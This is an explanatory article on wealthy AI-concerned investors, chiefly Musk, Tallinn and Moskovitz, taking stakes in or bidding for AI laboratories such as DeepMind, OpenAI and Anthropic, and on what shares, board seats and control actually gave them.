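# Investing in rival AI developers to watch or steer them

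## What a stake in an AI company gives its holder

Since about 2011, several wealthy people who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have invested in the companies developing it, and Elon Musk has also tried to buy such companies outright. Some of these investors wanted to see what the developers were doing, some to influence them, and some to prevent another owner from controlling a company. Musk gave the best-known account of wanting to see what developers were doing in a CNBC interview on 17 June 2014. He had invested in two AI start-ups, DeepMind and Vicarious, and said he was not seeking a return. *Elon Musk* (Weiss, 2014) quotes him as saying, "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on."

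When a young company sells new shares, the buyer's money goes to the company, which spends it on researchers and computers. Musk's investment therefore paid for a little of the work that worried him. He could have avoided most of this by buying existing shares from another holder, because the seller would have kept the money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that trades between investors after Anthropic's stock market listing did not change how much the AI company had raised. But private companies commonly restrict such sales, and a buyer of existing shares does not automatically get the seller's contractual rights to information.

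What a stake gives its holder also depends on its size. *The control key* (2023) puts Musk's investment in DeepMind at $5 million. Google bought the whole company in 2014 for $500 million, according to Business Insider. Musk's investment may have done little to speed DeepMind up, but it is also unclear how much it let him learn about the company's work.

### The investors and the laboratories

Here, "AI-concerned investors" means people who publicly hold that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and give that as a reason for investing in an AI developer. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, clearly fits this description. In 2014 he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", in remarks quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded that centre. *He's worried A.I.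 may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) describes how he has also given money to several other groups working on the danger. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was another early shareholder in DeepMind, though he fits the description less clearly.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety, according to a New York Times story excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded AI safety work before FTX collapsed in 2022.

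Their money went mainly to three laboratories (organisations that develop the most capable AI models). DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose backers said they would spend up to $1 billion on research for non-commercial uses (Fortune, 2015). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Musk founded his own laboratory, xAI, in 2023.

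| Date | Investor | Laboratory | Stake, gift or bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 2011 | Tallinn, Thiel | DeepMind | Minority stakes |
| 2012 or soon after | Musk | DeepMind | Minority stake of $5 million |
| 2013–14 | Musk | DeepMind | Attempt to buy the company, which went to Google |
| From December 2015 | Musk | OpenAI | Gifts of about $38 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | Grant of $30 million, with a board seat |
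| 2017–18 | Musk | OpenAI | Proposals for a majority stake or a merger with Tesla |
| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz | Anthropic | Minority stakes; Tallinn led the $124 million round |
| 2021 | FTX | Anthropic | Minority stake, later about 8% |
| February 2025 | Musk and other investors | OpenAI | Bid of $97.4 billion, which the board refused |

The word "rival" fits some of these cases only in hindsight. Musk had no AI laboratory when he bought into DeepMind, so he was a worried outsider rather than a competitor. By the time of the 2025 bid, he owned xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he acknowledged in court that xAI is a for-profit company. Tallinn and Moskovitz have never run a laboratory, but they have backed companies that compete with each other. Both gave early support to OpenAI and then helped to finance Anthropic.

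### What shares carry

A share is a claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. Most shares also carry votes, which holders use to elect directors and approve large decisions such as a sale. Non-voting shares carry only the financial claim. Investors in a private company mostly have to negotiate for anything else they want, since a private company has to publish far less than a listed one.

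The most valuable extra an investor can get is a seat on the board of directors. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve budgets and see confidential plans. But a director owes loyalty to the company and may not simply serve whoever appointed him. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer pressed Musk about his competing loyalties as an OpenAI director who was also running Tesla, and about his part in recruiting an OpenAI scientist to Tesla, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

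A board observer may attend meetings and read the board's papers but may not vote. Moskovitz had this position at Anthropic. Observers generally escape a director's legal duties, and in return the company can usually ask them to leave during sensitive discussions. Information rights, which are weaker still, are contract terms that entitle an investor to private documents such as accounts and budgets. Investors may also negotiate a veto over a sale of the company, but a whole class of shareholders usually holds it jointly, so one small investor cannot use it alone.

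What an investor gets depends partly on the size of the holding. A 1% holder usually gets a claim on profits, a vote too small to matter and perhaps some accounts. Financing contracts in American start-ups often grant information rights only above a minimum holding, which can be above or below 1%. Delaware, where many American companies register, also lets a shareholder of any size ask for certain records for a proper purpose. This right covers formal documents such as minutes and annual accounts, but includes no general right to see research.

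An investor with around 10% of a company can often get a board seat or an observer's place, along with fuller information rights. Leading the funding round, which means negotiating its terms and usually investing the most, matters more than the percentage. An investor named Razavi led Anthropic's $450 million round in May 2023, which valued the company at $5 billion, so the whole round bought roughly 9% of it. Forbes described her in 2026 as the only Anthropic investor with a board seat. Tallinn had led the $124 million round two years earlier and could have had a seat, but preferred that someone he trusted take it, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. A 10% holder with a seat is still only one of several directors, and the others can unite to outvote that holder.

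An owner with more than 50% of the votes can normally choose the directors, and through them the management, and approve or refuse a sale. Some decisions may need a larger majority. English law, for instance, requires 75% of the votes cast to change a company's constitution.

All of these are defaults, and a company's charter can separate voting rights from claims on profits. Anthropic has largely done this. Zinner reports that after the listing in November 2026 Amazon held 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%, in shares with a full claim on profits and no vote on general matters. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. That majority fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. An investor could therefore have a claim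 on more than a quarter of Anthropic's profits without a say in choosing any director. Shareholders that also supply Anthropic have other rights under their contracts with it, for example over the conditions for financing, which the size of their stakes doesn't reflect.

A donor to a nonprofit gets none of these rights by default. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a gift gives the donor no claim on profits and no vote. Donors who want influence have to obtain a board appointment or attach conditions to the money. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, for example, came with a board seat. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to PBS (2026), and sat on its board as a co-founder, but the gifts did not make him an owner. He later sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his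 claims.

### Five motives, and what each would need

People who defend these investments tend to treat several aims as one. An investor can have more than one aim, but a stake that serves one well may be useless for another.

To watch a company, an investor needs non-public information early enough for it to matter. A small stake can be sufficient if the contract is good or the founders are talkative. Musk said in 2017, in a remark quoted by Scarola, that the DeepMind investment gave him "more visibility into the rate at which things were improving", which is a modest but believable benefit. It is harder to find something to do with the information. When the CNBC interviewer asked Musk in 2014 what he could do about the dangers he saw, he answered that he did not know. Watching reduces a risk only if it leads the investor to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as warning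 someone or funding something.

An investor who wants to steer a company, rather than only watch it, needs votes, a board seat, a veto or leaders who will listen. The company must also be able to follow the investor's advice without falling so far behind its competitors that its restraint stops mattering. Tallinn has relied mostly on persuasion. He told the podcast Manifold in 2024 that part of his strategy was "to have a voice in a company", but that he did not try telling Anthropic's chief executive to stop, because it would not work. In 2026, he said on the same podcast that each individual stakeholder had less and less voice as Anthropic's board grew, and that events moved too fast to follow from out of town. An early investor's influence may therefore be weakest when the company's models are most powerful, unless a contract protects that influence.

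Tallinn's other stated aim was to displace investors who do not care about safety. This works only if the company has more offers of money than it wants to accept. If it is raising $100 million and has offers of $150 million, a safety-minded investor who gets $10 million of the round displaces $10 million of someone else's money, and the company raises the same total. If it has offers of only $90 million, the same $10 million displaces nobody and pays for more AI development. Even in an oversubscribed round, displacing an investor achieves little unless that investor would have influenced the company, for example by demanding faster releases. The displaced investor may also put the money into another laboratory.

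Tallinn was aware of the problem. He said his main constraint was to avoid accelerating the companies, so he was always a small investor. Investing small amounts limits both the harm and the benefit, since it displaces little money from indifferent investors. His claim also seems at odds with his leading Anthropic's first large round. Semafor reports that he was ambivalent about the company at the time and worried that creating another competitor was "proliferation".

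Keeping a company from another buyer takes either enough votes to block a sale or enough money to win the bidding, and the founders or directors must be willing to deal. A minority stake rarely suffices, partly because start-up contracts often oblige small shareholders to sell once a specified majority has accepted an offer. The investor must also be a better owner than the one he shuts out, which depends on what would have happened had he stayed away. The founders or directors may not agree. According to DW, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in 2026 that Elon Musk had first suggested taking 90% of its equity and had always wanted a majority, which made Altman "extremely uncomfortable". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) adds that, in Altman's account, Musk proposed a merger with Tesla as another route.

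The last motive is to earn money for safety work. It is the only one that requires no influence or information, so non-voting shares are enough. It works only if the shares rise in value, the investor sells them, and the proceeds do more good than the original investment did harm. Moskovitz gives a different reason for investing, saying that he and Tuna did so "to promote safety, not racing", where racing means developing AI faster and less carefully for fear of a competitor. But in early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the money will do.

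FTX's stake in Anthropic shows how a plan to watch or steer an AI developer can fail even when the investment succeeds. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% of the company and says institutional buyers paid a reported $884 million for it in 2024. FTX was bankrupt by then, and the money went towards repaying its creditors.

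## A small stake to keep watch: DeepMind, 2011 to 2015

An investor needs less from a company to watch it than to steer or buy it, and Musk's investment in DeepMind is the clearest attempt to use a stake for watching. He invested in 2012 or soon after, held about 3% of the company when Google bought it in January 2014, and never joined its board. The British company register, two books and testimony from the 2026 OpenAI trial now make it possible to check what he got for his money.

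### How the investors came in

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything the brain can, and very few investors at the time would fund that. Hassabis spent a year preparing for his first meeting with Thiel, whom he hoped to win over by talking about chess. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time). Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gave a similar figure of $2 million, for half the company, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. Mallaby thought the price absurdly low but said that Hassabis had nobody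 else to ask.

Tallinn became involved with DeepMind at the end of 2011. He has said that his investment fund skipped the company's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Companies House, the British company register, lists him as a director from 23 December 2011 until 24 January 2014, and a biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, also calls him a former director. He therefore had a vote on the board and a director's legal duties, although some accounts describe him only as an adviser.

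Musk met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference that Thiel's firm had organised. The firm had also invested in SpaceX, and Hassabis toured SpaceX's rocket factory. Over lunch in the canteen, Musk explained that a colony on Mars would preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, that Hassabis told Musk to add AI to his list of threats. In Metz and colleagues' version, Hassabis said the colony would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there.

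Musk said nothing for almost a minute. Isaacson writes that he then promptly invested $5 million "as a way to monitor what it was doing". This broke his own rule against investing in companies he did not run. The argument stayed with him. When CNBC asked him in 2014 about escaping to Mars, he replied that the AI would chase people there pretty quickly.

Mallaby gave the story a different ending at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that after the silence Musk wanted to do AI himself and so tried to buy the company. Mallaby compressed about a year into a few sentences and left out the small investment. He also thinks Musk's motive was to be the dominant industrialist of the century, while Isaacson, who had long access to Musk, accepts Musk's fear as sincere. Musk may well have had both motives, and buying a 3% stake is consistent with either.

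DeepMind's last annual return before the sale shows how much each shareholder owned. *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a Business Insider article republished by Pulse Nigeria, gives the figures for all but Tallinn.

| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | Seat on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Thiel's firm) | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | Yes, Luke Nosek |
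| Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | Yes |
| Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | Yes |
| Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | Yes |
| Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | No |
| Tallinn's fund | not given | about 1% | Yes |

Despite the headline, Thiel's firm held less than the three founders' combined stake of about 31%. Tallinn's holding was a third the size of Musk's (last two rows), yet Tallinn had a vote on the board and Musk had no seat. It probably helped that Tallinn had invested earlier, when the company was smaller and its shares were harder to sell. Musk may also never have asked for a seat.

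Even a board seat gave an investor little power over the founders. The register shows that the founders did not always hold a majority of the board, although a DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that they had. For most of 2011, Hassabis was one of three directors. From that December the founders held three of the five seats, and from June 2013, when an executive named Bart Swanson joined, three of six. In the last seven months, the other directors could have tied a vote if they had all agreed, though a chairman's casting vote, if there was one, would have broken the tie.

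Little is public about how Tallinn used his seat on DeepMind's board. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Pausing the AI Revolution?* describes him as investing in about half a dozen research laboratories, partly to have a say in decisions where he feared too much risk-taking. He has since told Semafor that "Plan A failed", and complained of people who are privately concerned about AI but publicly avoid doing anything about it.

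### What Musk could see

In the 2017 remark that Scarola quotes about the visibility his stake gave him, Musk added that AI was improving "far faster than people realize". When he invested, DeepMind was training a system to play old Atari video games such as Space Invaders and Breakout, and a shareholder on good terms with Hassabis could have heard about it early. But DeepMind published the first Atari results in December 2013, so his head start on that work was perhaps a year. He also didn't need the stake to learn the idea that alarmed him most, that a superintelligent machine might dispose of humanity, because he heard it over lunch.

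The sale of the company is a harder test, because a worried shareholder would have wanted early news of it more than of anything else. Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012, according to Metz and colleagues. Isaacson writes that Musk heard of Google's plan at the end of 2013 and was dismayed. If both dates are right, the talks had been going on for as long as a year before Musk, who had invested to keep watch, found out about them. He had no right to be told. Directors would normally learn of such an approach, and two of them were natural allies for him, since Nosek was his friend and Tallinn shared his fears. But directors usually have to keep the company's negotiations secret.

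Musk's best-known statement on the subject is his CNBC remark about keeping an eye on AI, which Fortune (2017) links to his investment in DeepMind before Google bought it. The remark may accurately describe why he bought the shares, but he made it in June 2014, five months after Google's purchase had ended his holding.

Musk responded to his alarm mostly by talking about it. According to Axios, he testified in 2026 that he had raised AI safety with "anyone and everyone", and recalled his brother telling him it was a buzzkill. In May 2015 he met privately with President Obama, explained the danger and suggested regulation. Musk told Isaacson that Obama understood but was not going to do anything about it. Having owned part of a leading laboratory may have made Musk more credible on the subject, but he probably would have got the meeting anyway as the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

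### What Google learned from Musk

A few weeks after the lunch with Hassabis, Isaacson writes, Musk also described DeepMind to Larry Page, the co-founder and then chief executive of Google. The two were old friends, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. The LessWrong essay *Book review* summarises Mallaby as saying that Musk bragged to Page about his investment, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company.

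If so, Musk's attempt to keep watch on DeepMind helped it end up with the owner he least wanted it to have, though how much it helped is less certain. Page had his own reasons to be interested, since his father had worked on early AI as an academic, and he wanted to invest after seeing a demonstration of the Atari system. DeepMind had also made itself visible in late 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor whose image-recognition work had just surprised the field, auctioned himself and two students, and DeepMind bid against Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu. Facebook later bid for DeepMind without any known help from Musk. Google would probably have noticed the company anyway, perhaps some months later. That delay could still have mattered to a start-up that was running short of money, but nobody can say whether it would have helped or hurt.

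This kind of leak can happen without bad faith. Investors tend to talk about the companies they fund, often to people rich enough to buy them. An investor worried about AI has an extra reason to talk, because warning people about the technology means telling them that it works. Musk could hardly have persuaded Page that AI was dangerous without also suggesting that it was coming.

The investors' names may have helped the founders in the talks with Google, since famous backers can suggest that a company is able to wait for a better offer. But Thiel, the largest investor, had given up on investing more by late 2012, according to the same *Book review*, because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby said Thiel's partners kept asking where the product was. In Mallaby's account, the pressure on Google came from Hassabis himself, who went to see Facebook's chief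 executive so that Google would move faster and not pull out.

### The sale and its conditions

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. The Hinton auction helped change his mind. Baidu had first offered $12 million for Hinton and his students. DeepMind dropped out early, and the bidding reached $44 million before Hinton stopped it and chose Google. A start-up could not pay such prices for researchers, and Hassabis was tired of raising money. He also wanted computing power, which Google could credibly promise.

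The register dates the change of ownership to 24 January 2014. All six directors, including the founders, left the board that day, and their replacements included an attorney registered at Google's Californian address. Google confirmed the purchase two days later but would not disclose the price. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, cited a report of $400 million from the technology site Re/code. Metz and colleagues give $650 million, and Mallaby, at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives £400 million, or $658 million. The $400 million figure may be £400 million with the wrong currency sign, though this is a guess. Musk was unhappy about the sale, although he profited from it. If all shares had an equal claim, his would have fetched about $20 million at a price of $650 million, roughly four times what he paid.

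DeepMind's founders got Google to agree to two conditions. Google could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any artificial general intelligence that resulted. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Hassabis also turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, seemed no more excited about AI than about other technologies. Over dinner, Zuckerberg had called AI amazing, but he was just as enthusiastic when Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing.

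None of these accounts credits an investor with either condition, although Tallinn was on the board throughout and may have supported them there. The founders had more bargaining power than the investors. Re/code's sources described the deal as largely a purchase of talent, and those people could have quit. Shareholders could only refuse to sell their shares, and the largest, Thiel's firm, had little reason to refuse. Business Insider calculated that it would have received about $164 million at a price of $600 million. People who want conditions on the sale of a laboratory may therefore do better to persuade its leading researchers than to buy a small stake in it.

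After January 2014 no outside shareholder could object if Google broke these conditions, because Google owned all of DeepMind and chose all of its directors. The founders could threaten to resign, and they later spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Google has since moved away from the military condition. Its 2018 AI principles ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that broke international norms, but it dropped both commitments in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post that explained the change.

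### One meeting at SpaceX

The safety board met only once, on 14 August 2015, almost nineteen months after the sale. Musk, who was a member, hosted the meeting in a conference room beside his office at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended.

By then Musk had no shares in DeepMind. He had a place on the board because Page had agreed to it, and this let him attend a meeting where DeepMind's leaders set out their plans. He seems to have had no such direct access when he owned 3% of the company. This is some evidence that his friendships and fame gave him more access to DeepMind than his shares did.

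The board was flawed from the start. It could hear about DeepMind's plans, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it could stop or delay a project, and Google owned everything it was supposed to oversee. Its members also did not trust one another. Metz and colleagues date a quarrel between Musk and Page to Musk's birthday party about a month before the meeting, while Isaacson places it at a party in 2013. Page looked forward to a future in which digital minds competed with human ones and the best won. When Musk objected, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours his own species. The two men stopped speaking soon afterwards.

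The worst problem was that two people at the meeting, Musk and Hoffman, were about to back a competitor, OpenAI, which launched that December. *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby writes that they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard "to double-cross" Hassabis. Mallaby gives this as the reason for Hassabis's anger, so the charge is at least partly Hassabis's own. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project, something like a Manhattan Project for AI, and a second laboratory under hostile owners ended that hope. After December, DeepMind could hardly keep briefing the same board.

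Musk gives a different reason for starting a competitor. He testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult (Fortune, 2026). He also told the jury that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On this account, he learned nothing at SpaceX that he needed and simply thought the board was a sham. Isaacson, who had the story from Musk's side, says that Musk dismissed the board in coarser terms and "so" began to hold dinners about countering Google.

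The dates don't fit either version very well. In Isaacson's telling, the failed meeting leads to the dinners, then to the talk with Obama, and then to Altman. But the talk with Obama was in May 2015 and the meeting was in August. Emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit show that Altman proposed a new AI project to him on 25 May, arguing that someone other than Google should get there first. Musk agreed to an outline for the laboratory on 24 June, seven weeks before the meeting with Hassabis, so disappointment with the safety board cannot have given him the idea of a competitor.

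Musk was already planning a rival when he hosted DeepMind's leaders at SpaceX, so the meeting did not turn him from a loyal adviser into a competitor. This clears him of part of the charge but makes another part worse, because he listened to their plans while preparing to compete with them. The plans may not have helped him. The quoted passage gives no example of a technique or project that OpenAI took from the meeting, and DeepMind does not seem to have acted as if it had lost valuable secrets. Mallaby said that the company fought to stop Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, from leaving for OpenAI, but otherwise felt far ahead and was not very worried until ChatGPT came out in 2022.

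Years of contact with DeepMind made Musk distrust the people who ran it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified in 2026 that Musk had brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in the early years, according to an article from The Verge that Digitpatrox copied. Mallaby writes that Musk denounced Hassabis as an evil genius and cited as evidence a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on.

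### Vicarious, and the price of watching

Musk said he had invested in two companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep watch. Vicarious was a Californian start-up that tried to build software modelled on how the brain handles vision, and later applied it to robots. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, led a $15 million investment in Vicarious in 2012, and Thiel's firm took part. Musk and Zuckerberg joined a $40 million round in March 2014, two months after Google's purchase of DeepMind ended Musk's stake there.

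Vicarious never became a leading laboratory. In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought it for a reported $100 million, and some of its researchers moved to DeepMind. Both of the companies Musk had chosen to watch thus ended up with the owner he had been most worried about. A shareholder in Vicarious would also have learned little about the large language models behind today's chatbots, because OpenAI and Google developed those while Vicarious was working on something else.

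An investor who buys shares in AI companies to watch the field has to guess, years ahead, which ones will be important. Musk guessed right once in two attempts, which was a good result for 2014. Holding many small stakes reduces the need to guess, and Tallinn has spread more than $100 million over more than 100 start-ups. But an investor with that many companies cannot follow each one closely, and founders have less reason to take his calls.

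The stake was a cheap way to watch DeepMind. Musk's $5 million probably brought him a profit, and it gave him a connection with one of the few groups then working seriously on general AI. If he had learned something alarming and specific, such as a plan to release a dangerous system, he could have gone to the founders or the press. He is not known to have learned anything of that kind while he was a shareholder. Late in 2013, he learned that Google was about to buy the company. He and Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal, but a 3% holding was little help in doing so.

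## Trying to buy the whole company

A majority owner can hold back a product or close a project, while a 3% holder can only ask. For an investor who thinks the coming years of AI research may decide whether humanity survives, this control matters far more than the share price. But most of a laboratory's value is in its researchers, who can leave, so a buyer needs their support as well as money.

People worried about AI tried and failed four times between 2013 and 2025 to take control of a leading laboratory or free one from its owner. Musk was behind three of the attempts, and DeepMind's founders were behind the other.

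### Bidding against Google for DeepMind

When Musk heard that Google was about to buy DeepMind, he and Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. At a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis on Skype for an hour. Isaacson, who dates the attempt to the end of 2013, reports that Musk told Hassabis the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry" (Page). Other accounts put the attempt in early 2014, which would have given Musk about three weeks at most to find several hundred million dollars before the sale closed on 24 January.

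None of the accounts gives a price for Musk's offer. Google was offering about $650 million, a large supply of computers and the two conditions that DeepMind's founders wanted. Most of Musk's wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX shares, which he would have had to sell or borrow against.

Musk had one possible source of strength in Nosek, a partner in Thiel's firm, which owned 27.4% of DeepMind. Together with Musk's 3.1%, that was almost as much as the three founders held. A block of that size might have made a sale to Google difficult, but the firm had its own investors to repay, and Google was offering it a large profit. Nosek also had a duty to DeepMind as a director while he was helping a competing bidder.

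Musk objected to Page himself. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) quotes his later remark to CNBC that Page had been "quite cavalier" about the danger of AI. Musk was more worried than Page, but that worry would not have bound him to anything as an owner. Google had at least agreed to conditions, though they turned out to be weak, and there is no record of Musk offering any. Under Musk, Hassabis would have depended on Musk's judgement instead of Page's, with less money and fewer computers.

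After losing DeepMind, Musk looked for another way to oppose it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from his later lawsuit. In one from February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". In another that April, he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI because the power of AI should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", a principle his co-founders held him to the following year.

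### DeepMind's attempt to buy its way out

DeepMind's founders soon had doubts of their own about Google. Hassabis and Suleyman planned to take the lab out of the company with $5 billion from backers who shared their concern about safety. In January 2017 Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion, although he had angered Hassabis little more than a year earlier by helping to fund OpenAI. Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, turned them down.

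Unlike Musk's bids, the plan gave no single person control. The new board would have had nine members: three from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet and three independents. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either side would have needed two of the independents for a majority. The backers would have supplied billions of dollars without getting their own block of seats. Much would have depended on who chose the independents and who could remove them.

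Mallaby writes that lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let DeepMind go, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Google never agreed. It owned all the shares and had no obligation to sell, and DeepMind had become much more valuable since 2014. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It can't have helped either that Hoffman joined the board of Microsoft, a competitor, in March 2017. Google ended discussions about some form of autonomy in 2021, and two years later it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

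The founders could threaten to resign, but they could not take Google's computers with them. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Ilya Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI systems, and wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo. An independent DeepMind would have had to buy its own processors or rent them.

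For that purpose, $5 billion was less than it sounds. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, so the money might have covered eight years of losses at that rate, but the cost of competitive research was rising fast. In December 2018 Musk told OpenAI it needed "billions per year immediately". An independent DeepMind would probably have had to look for a large commercial partner within a few years, as OpenAI did, and the partner would have wanted something in return. Still, the founders would have negotiated as the heads of an independent company, which they could not do as Google employees.

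### Musk's terms for OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders concluded in 2017 that a nonprofit could not raise enough for the computers they needed. In a July email, Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might ultimately take up to $10 billion of hardware. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat leading players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step, and he and his co-founders began negotiating over a for-profit company.

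Altman later testified that Musk had first suggested he get 90% of the equity. On 4 September Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about having between 50% and 60%. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

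Musk set out his plan for the board in an email on the night of 12 September. The first outside investors, mainly Musk himself, would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats between them. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", he wrote, "but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 members and perhaps 16. His four seats would fall from 57% of the board to a third with 12 members and a quarter with 16, which he called his minimum comfort level. If everyone else on such a board opposed his side, he added, "we should probably lose".

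Musk's terms would have let him keep control for as long as he liked, although they look like a reasonable compromise in which he provides most of the money and has control only at the start. He also proposed that nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors on a board of seven could refuse a newcomer. Musk's four could therefore refuse every candidate, and he would have lost his majority only if his own appointees voted to give it up. His co-founders could block newcomers too, but that would have left him in control.

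Sutskever and Brockman made the same objection in more general terms in an email on 20 September. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that his insistence on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, showed how much control mattered to him. They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once a company was close to AGI it would matter much more than any individual who worked there.

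Researchers can restrain an owner while the work still depends on them, as DeepMind's founders showed in 2014. Their leverage weakens as the company acquires more computers, more staff and a working system. An arrangement that is safe at first because the researchers could all leave may not be safe ten years later.

The email was about Altman as well as Musk. Its senders asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of financial return had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

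Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough," and said he would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay. Hoffman, who pledged $1 billion that year to DeepMind's effort to leave Google, paid for salaries and operations in the meantime, according to OpenAI (2024).

Most of these documents come from OpenAI, which chose them while fighting Musk in court. Musk gave the jury a different account in 2026. Bloomberg Government reports that he said his majority was meant to shrink quickly as other investors joined, and that his co-founders had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. Brockman's private notes give some support to this. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* quotes him asking in them, "Financially what will take me to $1B?", and his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. In November 2017 he also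 wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out."

But the objection doesn't depend on the motives of the people who made it. If Musk intended to give up control, he could have agreed to a date. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also said that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, but his account fits the September email, which gives no end date for Musk's control.

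### The proposal to join Tesla

Musk then argued for putting OpenAI inside Tesla. By OpenAI's account, he offered a budget of $1 billion that would grow rapidly. *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports Zilis's testimony that a seat for Altman on Tesla's board was at one point "on the table". On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that the only ways forward he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps of both. At least a day later, he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow" and called it "exactly right", though he thought that even then the chance of counterbalancing Google was small.

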